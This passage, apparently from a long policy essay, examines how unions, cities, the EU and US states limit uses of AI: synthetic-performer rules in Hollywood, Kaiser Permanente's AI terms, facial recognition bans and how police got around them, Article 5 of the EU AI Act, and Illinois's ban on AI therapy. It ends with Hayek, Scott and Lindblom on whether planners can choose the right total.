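The second comparison rules out some of the easiest excuses for using a synthetic. A producer couldn't justify one by saying that it can fall from a burning building and a person cannot, because a replica of a stunt performer can fall too, and the performer gets paid. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, says in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that the two technologies can do nearly the same things. A producer would have a better case for using a synthetic where the character is itself artificial.

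If the producer and the union can't agree, the union can go to arbitration. Crabtree-Ireland expects the whole process to take about a month, which is expensive for a production that has already booked its crew and locations.

The union may seek damages that are "not necessarily" limited to what a human would have earned for the role. Suppose an actor would have cost $50,000, a synthetic performer costs almost nothing, and the union wins half of such cases. If damages could not exceed the actor's pay, a studio that broke the rule would save $50,000 and pay at most $25,000 in damages on average. Damages would have to reach $100,000 to cancel the gain. The contract allows an award of that size but does not guarantee one.

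A common complaint is that the contract never defines "significant additional value". The World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually "didn't put up a fight" this year* (2026) goes much further, calling both Hollywood contracts a "coordinated betrayal", though the site generally opposes the unions' leadership. Crabtree-Ireland replies that studios don't know how an arbitrator would read "significant additional value" either, and that this uncertainty "is itself a deterrent". Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer, expects the two sides to work out the phrase's meaning on actual productions and write firmer language into the next contract.

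The union's reply is reasonable while synthetics are a novelty and studios have little to gain from them. It will be less convincing if the savings grow, or if a studio wins the first case. No arbitrator seems to have clarified the phrase yet. Lang (2026) reports in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* that the union has negotiated expanded AI protections in its television animation contracts. Members ratified those contracts in October, according to Ray (2026) in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*.

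A more serious weakness is that the test applies to one role at a time. Producers agree to a principle "strongly favoring human performances", but the contract attaches no number to it. If synthetics improve, they could pass the test in hundreds of separate roles, and nothing in the contract would trigger a review of the total.

A less noticed but possibly more important clause bars producers from using an actor's replica during a strike for anything that requires the actor's consent and that the actor could refuse to do. Without this rule, a studio could keep filming with scanned actors, and the union would lose much of its power to win anything else.

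The actors' contract won 91.42 percent of the vote, but turnout was only 19.25 percent, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* (Fuster, 2026). Fewer than 18 percent of eligible members voted yes. In 2023, after a long strike, turnout was about 38 percent and 78 percent of voters approved. Turnout may have been lower this time because, according to *SAG-AFTRA approves a four-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026), almost everyone expected the contract to pass. Members were also voting on pay, pensions and AI together, so the result is weak evidence of what they think of the rules on synthetics.

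### The Tilly tax

Before the talks, many people expected SAG-AFTRA to ask for a payment each time a production used a synthetic performer. The producer would pay into a fund the amount a union actor would have earned for the role. People in Hollywood called this the Tilly tax, after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress.

Suppose an actor costs $10,000 and an equally good synthetic costs $1,000. Without the tax, the studio saves $9,000 by using the synthetic. The tax would raise the synthetic's cost to $11,000, so the studio would use it only if it added more than $1,000 of value over the actor. This would have much the same effect as the "significant additional value" test, without requiring an arbitrator to decide what value means. Like a carbon tax, it would set a price and let studios decide how much to use.

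Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetics was still hypothetical. This is a weak objection, since the studios would owe nothing unless they used synthetics. But they would have had to fix a price for four years in a field that changes every few months. Actors also had a reason to hesitate, because a studio that pays a tax can claim that it has bought permission.

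Advertisers had already accepted a version of the payment. SAG-AFTRA (2025) signed a three-year contract for commercials that started in April 2025. If a synthetic performer appears in an advertisement with at least one human actor in a main on-camera role, the producer pays one and a half times the session fee (the basic fee for a day's filming), plus pension and health contributions. The terms are from a summary by the Joint Policy Committee (2025), which bargains for the advertising industry.

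If all the performers are synthetic, however, the producer and the union only have to negotiate the size of the contribution, "if any", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). An advertiser who replaces one of two actors therefore owes a fixed amount, but one who replaces both might owe nothing, even though the contract should probably be strongest in that case.

### Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American health insurer that runs its own hospitals and clinics, is a single employer with more than 240,000 staff. Its regions and departments buy much of their technology separately, so its AI use can grow through small decisions, as an industry's can. In August 2025 Kaiser agreed on AI terms with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its workers.

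Kochan, Kelly and Minster observed the talks and described them in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). Seventeen representatives from each side met six times. Kochan had advised both Kaiser and the unions on AI beforehand, and both could comment on a draft of the study. The study is fairly admiring of the talks, but it also records where the two sides disagreed.

The unions and managers mainly disagreed about when workers should get involved. The unions wanted a say from "inception", when managers are still deciding which problem to solve. Managers said that the start of implementation was sometimes the earliest realistic stage. One manager warned that the word "inception" would lead to constant grievances, because ideas and pilot projects begin all over the organization. By the time implementation starts, though, Kaiser may already have bought the system, so workers can influence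 only how it is used.

The unions also repeatedly asked for a list of the AI tools Kaiser was using, and managers repeatedly answered that compiling one might not be feasible. The lack of a count is a basic obstacle to deciding any aggregate, because a total has to be known before anyone can cap or review it.

The contract text, UNAC/UHCP's *AI and Technology* (2025), sets up a task force with five members from each side. The task force discusses technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regions and makes recommendations that managers do not have to follow. Kaiser must also inform the unions about new AI that monitors workers' productivity or performance. Disputes over this duty fall under local contracts and cannot go through the national agreement's procedures.

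These are modest powers, but an earlier agreement already protects Alliance members from layoffs caused by new technology. As on the docks in 1960, workers with secure jobs can be more flexible about machines.

Other Kaiser workers are much less content. The California Nurses Association bargains separately for 25,000 nurses, who held a one-day strike over AI in March 2026. In The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs* (2026), call-centre nurses say managers question them about calls longer than 15 minutes. In 2024 Kaiser also tested an AI system that rated their empathy and tone of voice. One nurse recalled holding back from comforting a woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer, because a longer call might lower the nurse's score. Kaiser says that it does not assess staff by average call length and that people oversee its AI tools.

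The Markup interviewed only seven current and former nurses, so it is hard to know how common these experiences are. The nurses' contract already requires Kaiser to announce new technology, but the union says Kaiser does not always do so. The union now asks members to report any AI they encounter. It also says it stopped a pilot programme to use cameras instead of staff at the bedsides of confused patients, which is a more concrete result than a right to make recommendations.

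### Workers without such a contract

Some unions cannot get even a promise of notice specific to AI. In Ontario, Canada, hospital workers may not strike, so an arbitration board sets their terms if talks fail. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked for notice whenever a hospital expected to use AI. In August 2026 a board covering 57 hospitals and 14,000 employees refused, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The board considered the existing clause on technological change broad enough to cover AI. This could help the union if hospitals apply the clause that way, but workers may have to file grievances to find out whether they will.

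Most American workers have no union to bargain for them, since only about one in ten belongs to one, and about one in 17 in the private sector. A film company outside the studios' association can ignore the rules on synthetic performers unless it signs a separate agreement with SAG-AFTRA. If such companies make cheap films without actors and audiences watch them, the big studios will demand looser terms in 2030.

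Bargaining by sector is one proposed solution. In Austria and France, collective agreements cover well over 90 percent of employees. Only about a tenth of French employees belong to a union, but the government can extend an agreement to every employer in an industry. *Clean Slate for Worker Power* (2020), by Sharon Block and Benjamin Sachs of Harvard Law School, proposed a similar system for the United States. Under the proposal, a union that had signed up a modest share of an industry's workers could demand talks for the whole industry.

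A 2022 New Zealand law let a union start talks on an agreement for an entire occupation or industry if it had the support of either 1,000 of the workers the agreement would cover or 10 percent of them. A new government repealed the law in December 2023, before anyone had completed an agreement.

California has a narrower version, a council that can raise minimum pay at large fast-food chains. It can't set rules on other working conditions, only propose them to state agencies. Raising pay without limiting automation would give restaurants another reason to install ordering kiosks, so such a council probably needs authority over both.

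### People who are not at the table

An industry-wide contract stops employers from undercutting one another, but customers may benefit from some of that undercutting. If every port on a coast accepts the same staffing rule, no port there can offer lower prices by dropping it, and importers and shoppers pay part of the cost. They also pay when talks fail. The law firm Husch Blackwell (2025) reports that the three-day dock strike in 2024 caused a surge in shipping prices and cargo backlogs at 36 ports.

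Outsiders sometimes find another way to object, as the freight companies did when they complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal labour regulator, about the west coast container charge. Film audiences can refuse to watch synthetic actors, but patients have less choice. Only union and management representatives took part in the Kaiser negotiations, though they talked at length about patients' trust.

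Future workers are even easier to overlook, because they do not yet have a vote. The 1960 income guarantee protected fully registered men and left out anyone the docks might have hired later. On the east coast, new dockworkers now start at $30 an hour while experienced ones earn $54, though new workers reach the top rate after four years. In film, synthetic performers may first replace actors in small roles, where many careers begin.

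Unions have some reason to protect newcomers, whose work helps pay for older members' benefits. The writers' health fund ran short partly because writers had fewer jobs. But a union can also protect its current members by letting the workforce shrink as they retire, and employers will often agree to that because it costs them little.

A government could give outsiders a seat. California's fast-food council has nine voting members, eight of whom represent restaurants or workers. The ninth represents the public and can break a tie among the other eight.

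## Banning one use of AI: facial recognition in cities and the EU's prohibited practices

The contracts in Hollywood and on the docks bind only the employers and workers they cover, but a legislature can cap a use of AI at zero by banning it throughout its territory, or at least in every agency it controls.

A cap of zero is simple to run. Nobody has to decide how many uses to allow or who gets them, and any use an inspector finds is a violation. But it also bans the most valuable uses. In the stove example, the household that most wanted a stove gained almost $20 a year from it, so a total ban would make sense only if each stove did about $20 of harm a year, or if the town had no affordable way to enforce a higher cap.

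### San Francisco's 2019 ordinance

Facial recognition software maps the features of a face in a photo or video and searches a database for similar faces. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first US city to ban its own agencies from using it. The vote was eight to one, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*, and Fortune (2019) reported little local opposition. The police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, as the Las Vegas Review-Journal noted, so the ban probably disrupted little of their work.

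The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019) forbids city departments to "obtain, retain, access, or use" facial recognition or any information from it. A department that receives a match without asking for one does not break the law as long as it logs the event in its annual surveillance report. The ban does not apply to businesses, residents, or federally regulated parts of the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff can exempt an investigation by certifying in writing that they need a particular tool.

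The ordinance treats other surveillance tools, such as licence-plate readers and gunshot detectors, more flexibly. A department first reports on a tool's cost and likely effect on civil rights. A city technology committee then drafts a policy and holds a public hearing, and the Board of Supervisors votes on the policy. Later purchases that fit an approved policy need no further vote, much as a solar plant can rely on a programmatic review.

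The supervisors soon had to amend the ban. It prohibited departments from even possessing the technology, so they could not lawfully own a phone that unlocks by recognizing its user's face. In December 2019 the supervisors voted unanimously to allow devices with built-in face recognition if a department needs them for other purposes, cannot delete the function and does not use it. The same amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (2019), protects the city from lawsuits over violations that it corrects within 30 days of a complaint.

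In March 2024, San Francisco voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the rules on other surveillance tools but left the ban on facial recognition in place. Under the current San Francisco Administrative Code, police may use a new tool for a year before they submit a policy, and may then keep using it unless the supervisors vote to reject the policy. Previously, police could not use a new tool unless the supervisors approved it.

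In December 2024 the supervisors also reduced the reporting requirements. After the first report, departments report every two years instead of every year, and they no longer have to list a tool's annual cost or the outside bodies that received its data. In return, *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) requires the technology committee's staff to publish, twice a year, the number of tools in use that still lack an approved policy, a kind of aggregate that cities rarely count.

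### Searches by other agencies

A city can ban its own police from running facial recognition searches, but police in the next town may still be free to run them. In a 2020 gun case, San Francisco police put a surveillance photo in a bulletin to neighbouring agencies, and a regional intelligence centre ran the search, according to Techdirt's *California Intelligence Center's Facial Recognition Searches*. The police had asked for help finding the man, so they could say they had not asked for a facial recognition search.

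Biometric Update, summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that San Francisco police directly asked outside agencies for at least five searches, none of which succeeded. Police in Austin, Texas, which also has a ban, made 13 such requests. San Francisco police later admitted getting around the ban six times, according to Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use*.

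This is displacement, but six admitted requests in about five years is very few for a large police force, which suggests that the ban prevented most of the searches its officers would have made. However, the count covers only recorded requests. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, said that "police are using it but not saying they are using it."

The wording of a ban can make displacement easier. The December 2019 amendment limited San Francisco's ban to facial recognition on city-issued software and devices, which lets a lawyer argue that a search on another agency's computer falls outside it. The rule that officers may not request results supports the opposite reading. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, told The Markup (2021) that officers could use results from outside agencies and businesses despite the city's ban. A lawyer for the American Civil Liberties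 Union (ACLU) replied that the law had no such exception.

Past searches can also have effects after a policy changes. Blake (2026) reports in *Despite MPD ban, facial recognition technology is still present* that Milwaukee's police no longer use facial recognition, but cases involving past searches are still in the courts.

### Portland's ban on private use

In September 2020 the city council in Portland, Oregon, unanimously banned city bureaus from using facial recognition and, from January 2021, banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. ITPro's *Portland, Ore. passes a law banning facial-recognition technology* reports that Amazon spent $24,000 lobbying against the ban and that the council refused the state's bankers an exemption.

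The City of Portland's *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities* still lets people unlock their own phones with their faces. It also exempts face detection on social media and any use that another law requires. Anyone injured by a violation can sue without waiting for the city to enforce the ban, and can recover actual damages or $1,000 for each day the violation lasts, whichever is greater.

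The first lawsuit was against Jacksons, a chain of convenience stores. Customers at three of its 33 Portland stores allegedly had to look into a camera and have their faces checked against a blacklist before they could enter. Stein points out in *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires* that the ordinance does not explain how to count the days for which a customer can claim damages. If a store scans everyone for a year and a customer visits ten times, the customer could claim $10,000 if only the days of the visits count, or $365,000 if every day counts. With 1,000 such customers, the store would owe either $10 million or $365 million. Such an uncertain penalty may deter businesses, but a judge may hesitate to apply it in full.

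Baltimore's ban, also from 2021, had a sunset clause and lapsed at the end of 2022 because the council did not renew it. Local interest in regulating private uses has since revived. Erie County in New York State banned businesses from collecting biometric data after the supermarket chain Wegmans used facial recognition, according to Next City's *Retailers are collecting your biometrics. Some local governments are fighting back* (2026).

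### Virginia and New Orleans replace their bans

Virginia's 2021 law barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature expressly authorized it. A year later, the legislature authorized it with conditions. The software must score at least 98 percent in federal accuracy tests across demographic groups, police may not use it to track people live, and a match alone cannot justify an arrest. Security Sales & Integration's *New Orleans Reverses Facial Recognition Ban Amid Rising Murder Rate* says New Orleans also adopted the rule on arrests. In effect, Virginia's ban was a pause that made legislators decide the rules before police departments settled them through individual purchases.

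New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that police had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020). In 2022, at the mayor's request, the council let detectives use it to search for specific suspects in violent crimes. Detectives had to send a still image to a state centre, where two trained examiners had to agree on any match. The police had to report their searches to the council and could not use the technology as a general "surveillance tool".

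The approved method led to no arrests in its first nine months, according to Verite News (2023). By May 2025 the police had told the council of only one case in which a search helped lead to an arrest, according to The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025).

Meanwhile, some officers had found a quicker way to identify suspects through Project NOLA, a non-profit run by a former policeman, Bryan Lagarde. It has access to about 5,000 cameras on private property, more than 200 of which could recognize faces. From early 2023, the system compared passers-by with a watch list and sent the names and locations of possible matches to officers' phones. Project NOLA claimed to have helped with at least 34 arrests. The Washington Post found that at least four people arrested with its help faced only nonviolent charges, and that the police had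 left all the cases out of their reports to the council.

The network grew through small decisions of the kind Kahn described. A bar owner hosts a camera because it makes the staff feel safer, and can unplug it at any time. Lagarde told Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025) that this makes the system "a community's choice". But each host decides only about one camera, and the people walking past have no say. Nobody in New Orleans had voted on whether the city should have the country's first live facial recognition network.

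The city's top prosecutor compared Lagarde's tips to a resident looking out of her window and reporting a crime. The comparison works for one tip but is much weaker for a system that checks everyone on the street against a list. It also leaves out that the police had often gone to Lagarde for help. Ryan Calo, a law professor, called the arrangement a "shell game" that could avoid the limits courts place on the police.

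The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025. She supports the technology and would like the city to run its own system under clear rules. A council member proposed an ordinance that would let police work with networks like Project NOLA, but withdrew it that August, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). The ACLU of Louisiana says the idea of a city-run system has also stalled because of fear that federal or state agencies would take it over.

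The pause may not have lasted. Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites emails in which officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects in November 2025. Stanley, who works for the ACLU, had no later records. But when a researcher complained, the police department answered that the requests did not count as a "use" of facial recognition. A council that wants to limit a technology evidently has to define "use" to include asking someone else to use it.

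### Crime and wrongful arrests

The Washington Post counted at least eight Americans wrongfully arrested because of facial recognition. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not tell defendants that they used it. Requiring a witness to confirm a match offers limited protection, because the software picks out people who look like the suspect, and a witness shown a lineup may pick the same wrong face. The New Orleans Police Department's draft policy, *Facial Recognition and Characteristic Tracking for Criminal Investigations*, therefore forbids an arrest based only on a match and a lineup.

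In a 2024 study of 268 US cities between 1997 and 2020, Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues found that violent crime, especially homicide, fell after police adopted facial recognition. They found no increase in racial disparities in arrests for violent crimes, although some of the same researchers had linked the technology to wider racial disparities in arrests in an earlier study. A police department that buys facial recognition may also be buying other tools and hiring more detectives, so the fall in crime could have other causes. Nobody seems to have measured how the bans affected crime, and San Francisco would be a poor test because its police were not using the technology before its ban.

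### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. Most uses face no special rules. "High-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, must meet safety requirements, and Article 5 bans a short list of practices. The original bans took effect on February 2, 2025.

| Banned practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies if significant harm is likely |
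| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | Applies if significant harm is likely |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Applies if it leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies if based only on profiling or personality |
| Scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build a recognition database | Applies to untargeted scraping |
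| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical and safety uses are legal |
| Inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data | Some sorting of lawfully collected data is legal |
| Live biometric identification by police in public places | Three exceptions |

Because of the limits in the right-hand column, a company can still use AI to persuade people, and a police force can still use it to predict where crimes will happen. The ban on inferring emotions is broader. Kaiser Permanente's test of software that rated nurses' empathy and tone of voice could well have been illegal in the EU.

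Police may use live identification to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing such uses, and police then need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each one. In an emergency they can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop and delete the data.

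National authorities must report on these uses every year, and the European Commission publishes the combined figures. These would let people see whether individually justified exceptions were becoming routine, which New Orleans officials could not do. The Act sets no limit on the total number of uses.

The Act also exempts national security, and it allows searches of recorded footage, though it classes them as high-risk. In March 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, including the Budapest Pride march. Digital rights groups argued that this broke Article 5. Whether it does depends partly on how soon after filming a search stops counting as live. Tens of thousands of people still marched that June, and police later said they would not fine those who attended.

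### Fines and the yearly review

A company that breaks Article 5 can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a police force that ignores the ban might pay nothing.

Fines under Article 5 became available in August 2025, but many governments were late in naming the agencies that would impose them. No regulator appears to have announced one yet. Enforcement of older privacy law shows that fines may not be enough. Several European regulators have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built its database by scraping billions of faces. The Dutch fine, in 2024, was €30.5 million. Clearview has no offices in the EU, and the regulators have had great trouble collecting.

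The Commission must consider every year whether the list of bans needs to change. It can add high-risk uses itself, within limits, but only the European Parliament and the member states can change the bans in Article 5, by passing a new law. This makes the bans harder to weaken quietly but slower to correct.

The EU first added to its list of prohibited practices in 2026. Around the start of that year, users of Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced large numbers of sexualized images of real women and of children. The EU responded by banning, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. This use of AI had few defenders and had already spread before the EU banned it.

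The same package postponed most of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. A ban needs fewer standards, so the EU could start forbidding some uses almost three years before it was ready to supervise the high-risk uses it permits.

### Illinois and AI therapy

In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from providing therapy. Under the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, a licensed therapist may use AI for paperwork, and for recording or transcribing sessions if the client agrees in writing. The AI may not talk to clients as a therapist, make treatment decisions or infer a client's emotions. A therapist must review any treatment plan it suggests. Companies also may not offer AI therapy to the public without a licensed professional. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

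Legislators worried about chatbots that had encouraged dangerous behaviour in vulnerable people. Illinois already allowed only licensed people to practise therapy, so the ban extends that rule to AI. It also protects therapists from cheaper competition, and their professional association supported it.

The ban has a serious drawback if some AI therapy works. In a trial at Dartmouth College that Michael Heinz and colleagues published in 2025, people with depression who used a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks reported that their symptoms fell by 51 percent on average, a much larger improvement than in a group on a waiting list. The trial had only 210 participants, and staff monitored the chatbot's messages for safety. Comparing the chatbot with a waiting list also cannot show that it is as good as a therapist, but the comparison is relevant to the many people who need therapy and are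 on a waiting list or cannot afford treatment.

Ash, an app designed for therapy, stopped serving users in Illinois, but people there can still easily describe their problems to ChatGPT, which is not presented as a therapist. The law could therefore push some people from a specialized product to a general one. A rule like Virginia's, which allowed software that passed a test, would have given developers a reason to prove their products were safe.

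### Federal override of state laws

Companies complain that 50 states could each pass a reasonable AI law and together create a set of rules that no legislature would have chosen. This complaint applies Kahn's argument to regulation itself, and it is fair, since a small developer may struggle to follow dozens of different laws.

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it that July. Supporters tried to add it to the annual defence bill in the autumn and failed.

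In December 2025 President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so he also called for a federal statute that would. The White House sent Congress an outline for one in March 2026. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a general override.

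The 2025 order said that the proposed statute should spare state laws on child safety and on states' own use of AI. A ban like San Francisco's, which restricts a government's own use of the technology, would therefore be fairly safe. Illinois's ban on AI therapy and Portland's ban on facial recognition in shops would be at greater risk because they restrict private companies.

Moving a decision to a higher level helps only if someone at that level makes it. Congress could set national rules for AI, but if it overrode state laws without setting any, it would remove the states' limits without replacing them.

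### Banning early or waiting for evidence

Collingridge's point that a technology is easiest to change while it is new also applies to bans. San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition when the city banned it, according to MIT Technology Review, and few residents objected. Once a technology is in use, its supporters can cite each success as a reason to keep it. Kirkpatrick defended live alerts by pointing to the hunt for ten escaped prisoners, one of whom Project NOLA's cameras had tracked, according to Biometric Update.

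The objection to an early ban is that it rests on early evidence. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, said in 2019 that San Francisco's ban would leave the city "frozen in time with outdated technology". The strength of this objection depends on the reason for the ban.

Suppose cameras scan 50,000 people a day, five of whom are on a watch list. If the software wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000, it sends about 50 false alerts a day and at most five correct ones, so at least ten of every 11 alerts are wrong. If the error rate falls to one in 100,000, it sends about one false alert every two days. A ban justified by false matches should be reconsidered at that point. But someone who objects to the government tracking people around the city has more reason to worry about the more accurate software.

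San Francisco's ordinance cites both racial injustice and freedom from constant monitoring. Portland's relies more on errors and describes itself as a safeguard until "better infrastructure and policies are in place", but it sets no date for checking whether they are. Virginia requires software to reach a specified accuracy score, which better fits concerns about errors and racial injustice. For live tracking, where accuracy is not the main worry, it seems wiser to keep the ban and vote on narrow exceptions.

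Portland is now considering a broader pause. In November 2026, its council president proposed a one-year moratorium on new city AI contracts that would also restrict the expansion of existing systems, according to The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council to Weigh Year-Long Moratorium on New AI Tools* (2026). One existing system is a police pilot that scans suspects' devices for child sexual abuse material. Few residents would want to ban that use permanently, and it would make sense to exempt it while the council decides about the rest.

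## Can anyone know the right total? Hayek, Scott and their critics

A legislature can ban a use of AI by judging only that it does more harm than good, but it has to choose a number to set a cap above zero. Critics of planning argue that no central authority can know enough to choose well, or that the people choosing would impose unfair losses on others even if they knew enough.

### Hayek and the price of tin

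In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) answered socialists who thought a central board could run an economy. He granted that a board of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But production also depends on knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is idle or which ship is sailing half empty. The knowledge problem, as economists call it, is that these facts are scattered among thousands of people, and many go out of date before anyone could report them.

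In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarce, either because a mine has closed or because somebody has found a new use for the metal. The price rises, and firms that use tin don't need to know why. Those that can easily switch to something else do so, and those that need tin most keep buying it. Thousands of people use less tin without an order from anyone, though only a handful know the cause. A central board would have to ask every firm how much it could spare.

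Statistics would not give the board the knowledge it lacks. To add things up, a statistician has to treat items that differ in quality or location as identical. The US sulphur dioxide programme had this fault, because under its allowances a ton emitted upwind of a city counted the same as a ton emitted in open country.

The price of tin works as a signal because buyers pay for the tin they use, but a stove's owner pays nothing for its smoke and so has no price to respond to. Hayek accepted this point in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he gave factory smoke and deforestation as examples of harms that need some substitute for the price system. His argument is therefore much stronger against a board that runs the tin industry than against a limit on smoke.

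But whoever sets the cap still has to know something about costs and benefits. In the example of the 1,000 households, the best cap was 600 stoves, and a cap of 200 was no better than none. The town would choose 200 if it underestimated each stove's value to its owner by $8 a year. Only the households know the true value, and they would have a reason to exaggerate it if the town asked.

The town would also choose 200 if it thought each stove did $16 of harm instead of $8. With these numbers, a town that knows what stoves are worth will do better with a cap than without one, unless it overestimates the harm by a factor of two or more. If it underestimates the harm, the cap will be too loose but will still help a little. Congress underestimated the harm from sulphur dioxide, and its programme was still well worth having.

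### Scott on forests and villages

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the American political scientist James Scott tried to explain why confident governments so often make large mistakes. Officials can tax or manage only what they can measure, so they simplify the society they govern with maps, land registers and permanent surnames. Scott called this making a society legible. He did not think it was always harmful, since a health department needs records to trace an epidemic.

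Scott thought the worst disasters required three other conditions. Planners had to believe that experts could redesign society on scientific lines, a confidence he called high-modernist. An authoritarian state had to be willing to force the design on people. And civil society, meaning groups such as unions, churches and a free press, had to be too weak to resist.

His first example is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters calculated how much timber a standard tree would yield at each age, then planted rows of same-age spruce or pine to match their tables. The first crop was very profitable. But DeLong (1999), reviewing the book in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, writes that clearing the undergrowth drove out insects, birds and mammals, that the soil lost nutrients without rotting wood, and that storms and pests did more damage because the trees were so alike. Scott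 cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce.

The historians Hölzl and Oosthoek qualify this account in *State Forestry in Northern Europe*. They point out that no central administration ran Germany's forests except under the Nazis and in communist East Germany. They also report that shrinking forest cover in the German states began to recover relatively early, around the time modern forestry arrived. Industrialization and the growth of cities often came at the same time, so forestry may not be the only cause of the recovery. Hölzl and Oosthoek do agree with Scott that state forestry was partly an attempt to control land and people.

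Foresters also disagreed among themselves. By the 1880s some were warning that single-species planting in Germany was spreading disease and exhausting the soil. In Sweden, Henrik Hesselman, a government scientist who also wanted higher timber yields, recommended mixed woodland suited to each site. In 1922 he called pure fir plantations on old beech land "abominations". Experts working for a state can notice what their colleagues' tables leave out, though in Germany the warnings came long after the planting had begun.

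Scott's harsher example is Tanzania, where President Julius Nyerere wanted scattered farmers to live in villages so that the government could provide schools, clinics and clean water. Between 1973 and 1976 officials moved about five million people. According to DeLong, many ended up on poor soil, or too far from their fields to guard the crops. Crowding spread cholera and livestock disease. Scott thought the damage would have been worse if the state had been stronger and the farmers less skilled at smuggling, running away and working slowly.

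In *Self-Reliance and the State*, the historian Lal (2012) objects that Scott treats Tanzania as one more case of what modern states do. She thinks this makes an African project look like a poor copy of a Western one and leaves out Nyerere's particular kind of socialism, which drew on an idealized African family and on Maoist China. She also faults Scott for treating the state as a single actor and ignoring what villagers made of the policy. Her criticisms concern Scott's explanation much more than the harm he describes.

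She also stresses that the policy began in 1967 as a call for volunteers and became compulsory only in 1973. This matters for the knowledge problem because, while moving was voluntary, a family that knew the new land was bad could stay where it was, and officials could learn something from the refusal. They lost that information once moving became compulsory. Even the voluntary period involved some coercion, since a 1968 order let village committees punish "idlers" who did not join in communal work.

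DeLong's main complaint was that Scott had restated Hayek's argument and barely acknowledged it. Scott's and Hayek's arguments overlap, but Scott did not share Hayek's faith in markets and thought that big companies also force people and places into standard forms.

Neither of Scott's examples is much like a cap on emissions. Tanzanian officials decided where each family would live, while a carbon cap lets each firm decide how to comply. Portland's planners also face elections, lawsuits and referendums, which Nyerere's officials did not. Scott's warning about measurement still applies to Portland's planners, since they can count acres much more easily than they can assess why people want to live there.

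### Lindblom's small steps

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom rejected the idea of deciding the whole at once. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he imagined an official setting inflation policy. Under the textbook method, the official would list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, rank them, and compare all possible policies against the list. Lindblom thought nobody could do this for a complicated problem. Real officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and expect to try again.

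Lindblom thought that changing policy in small steps was usually better as well as easier. Past steps give some idea of what a similar step will do, and officials can reverse a small mistake before it does much harm. People can also agree on a step without agreeing on its purpose. In Congress, liberals supported wider old-age insurance because they wanted a stronger welfare state, while conservatives hoped it would reduce union demands for private pensions.

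But small, sensible steps also closed the Ithaca railway and drained the Everglades. Lindblom's method depends on somebody noticing the damage while it can still be reversed. He expected this because most important interests have a watchdog, an agency or pressure group that objects when a policy hurts them. That is plausible for pensioners, but less so for people who would have paid to keep the trains and never knew the line was at risk, or for people who might have moved to a city if it had built more homes.

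In 1967 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a compromise called mixed scanning. He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other examining the places where the first shows something unusual. Officials would review the general direction from time to time and make small decisions in between. A programmatic review followed by separate permits works in much the same way.

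### The costs of deciding together

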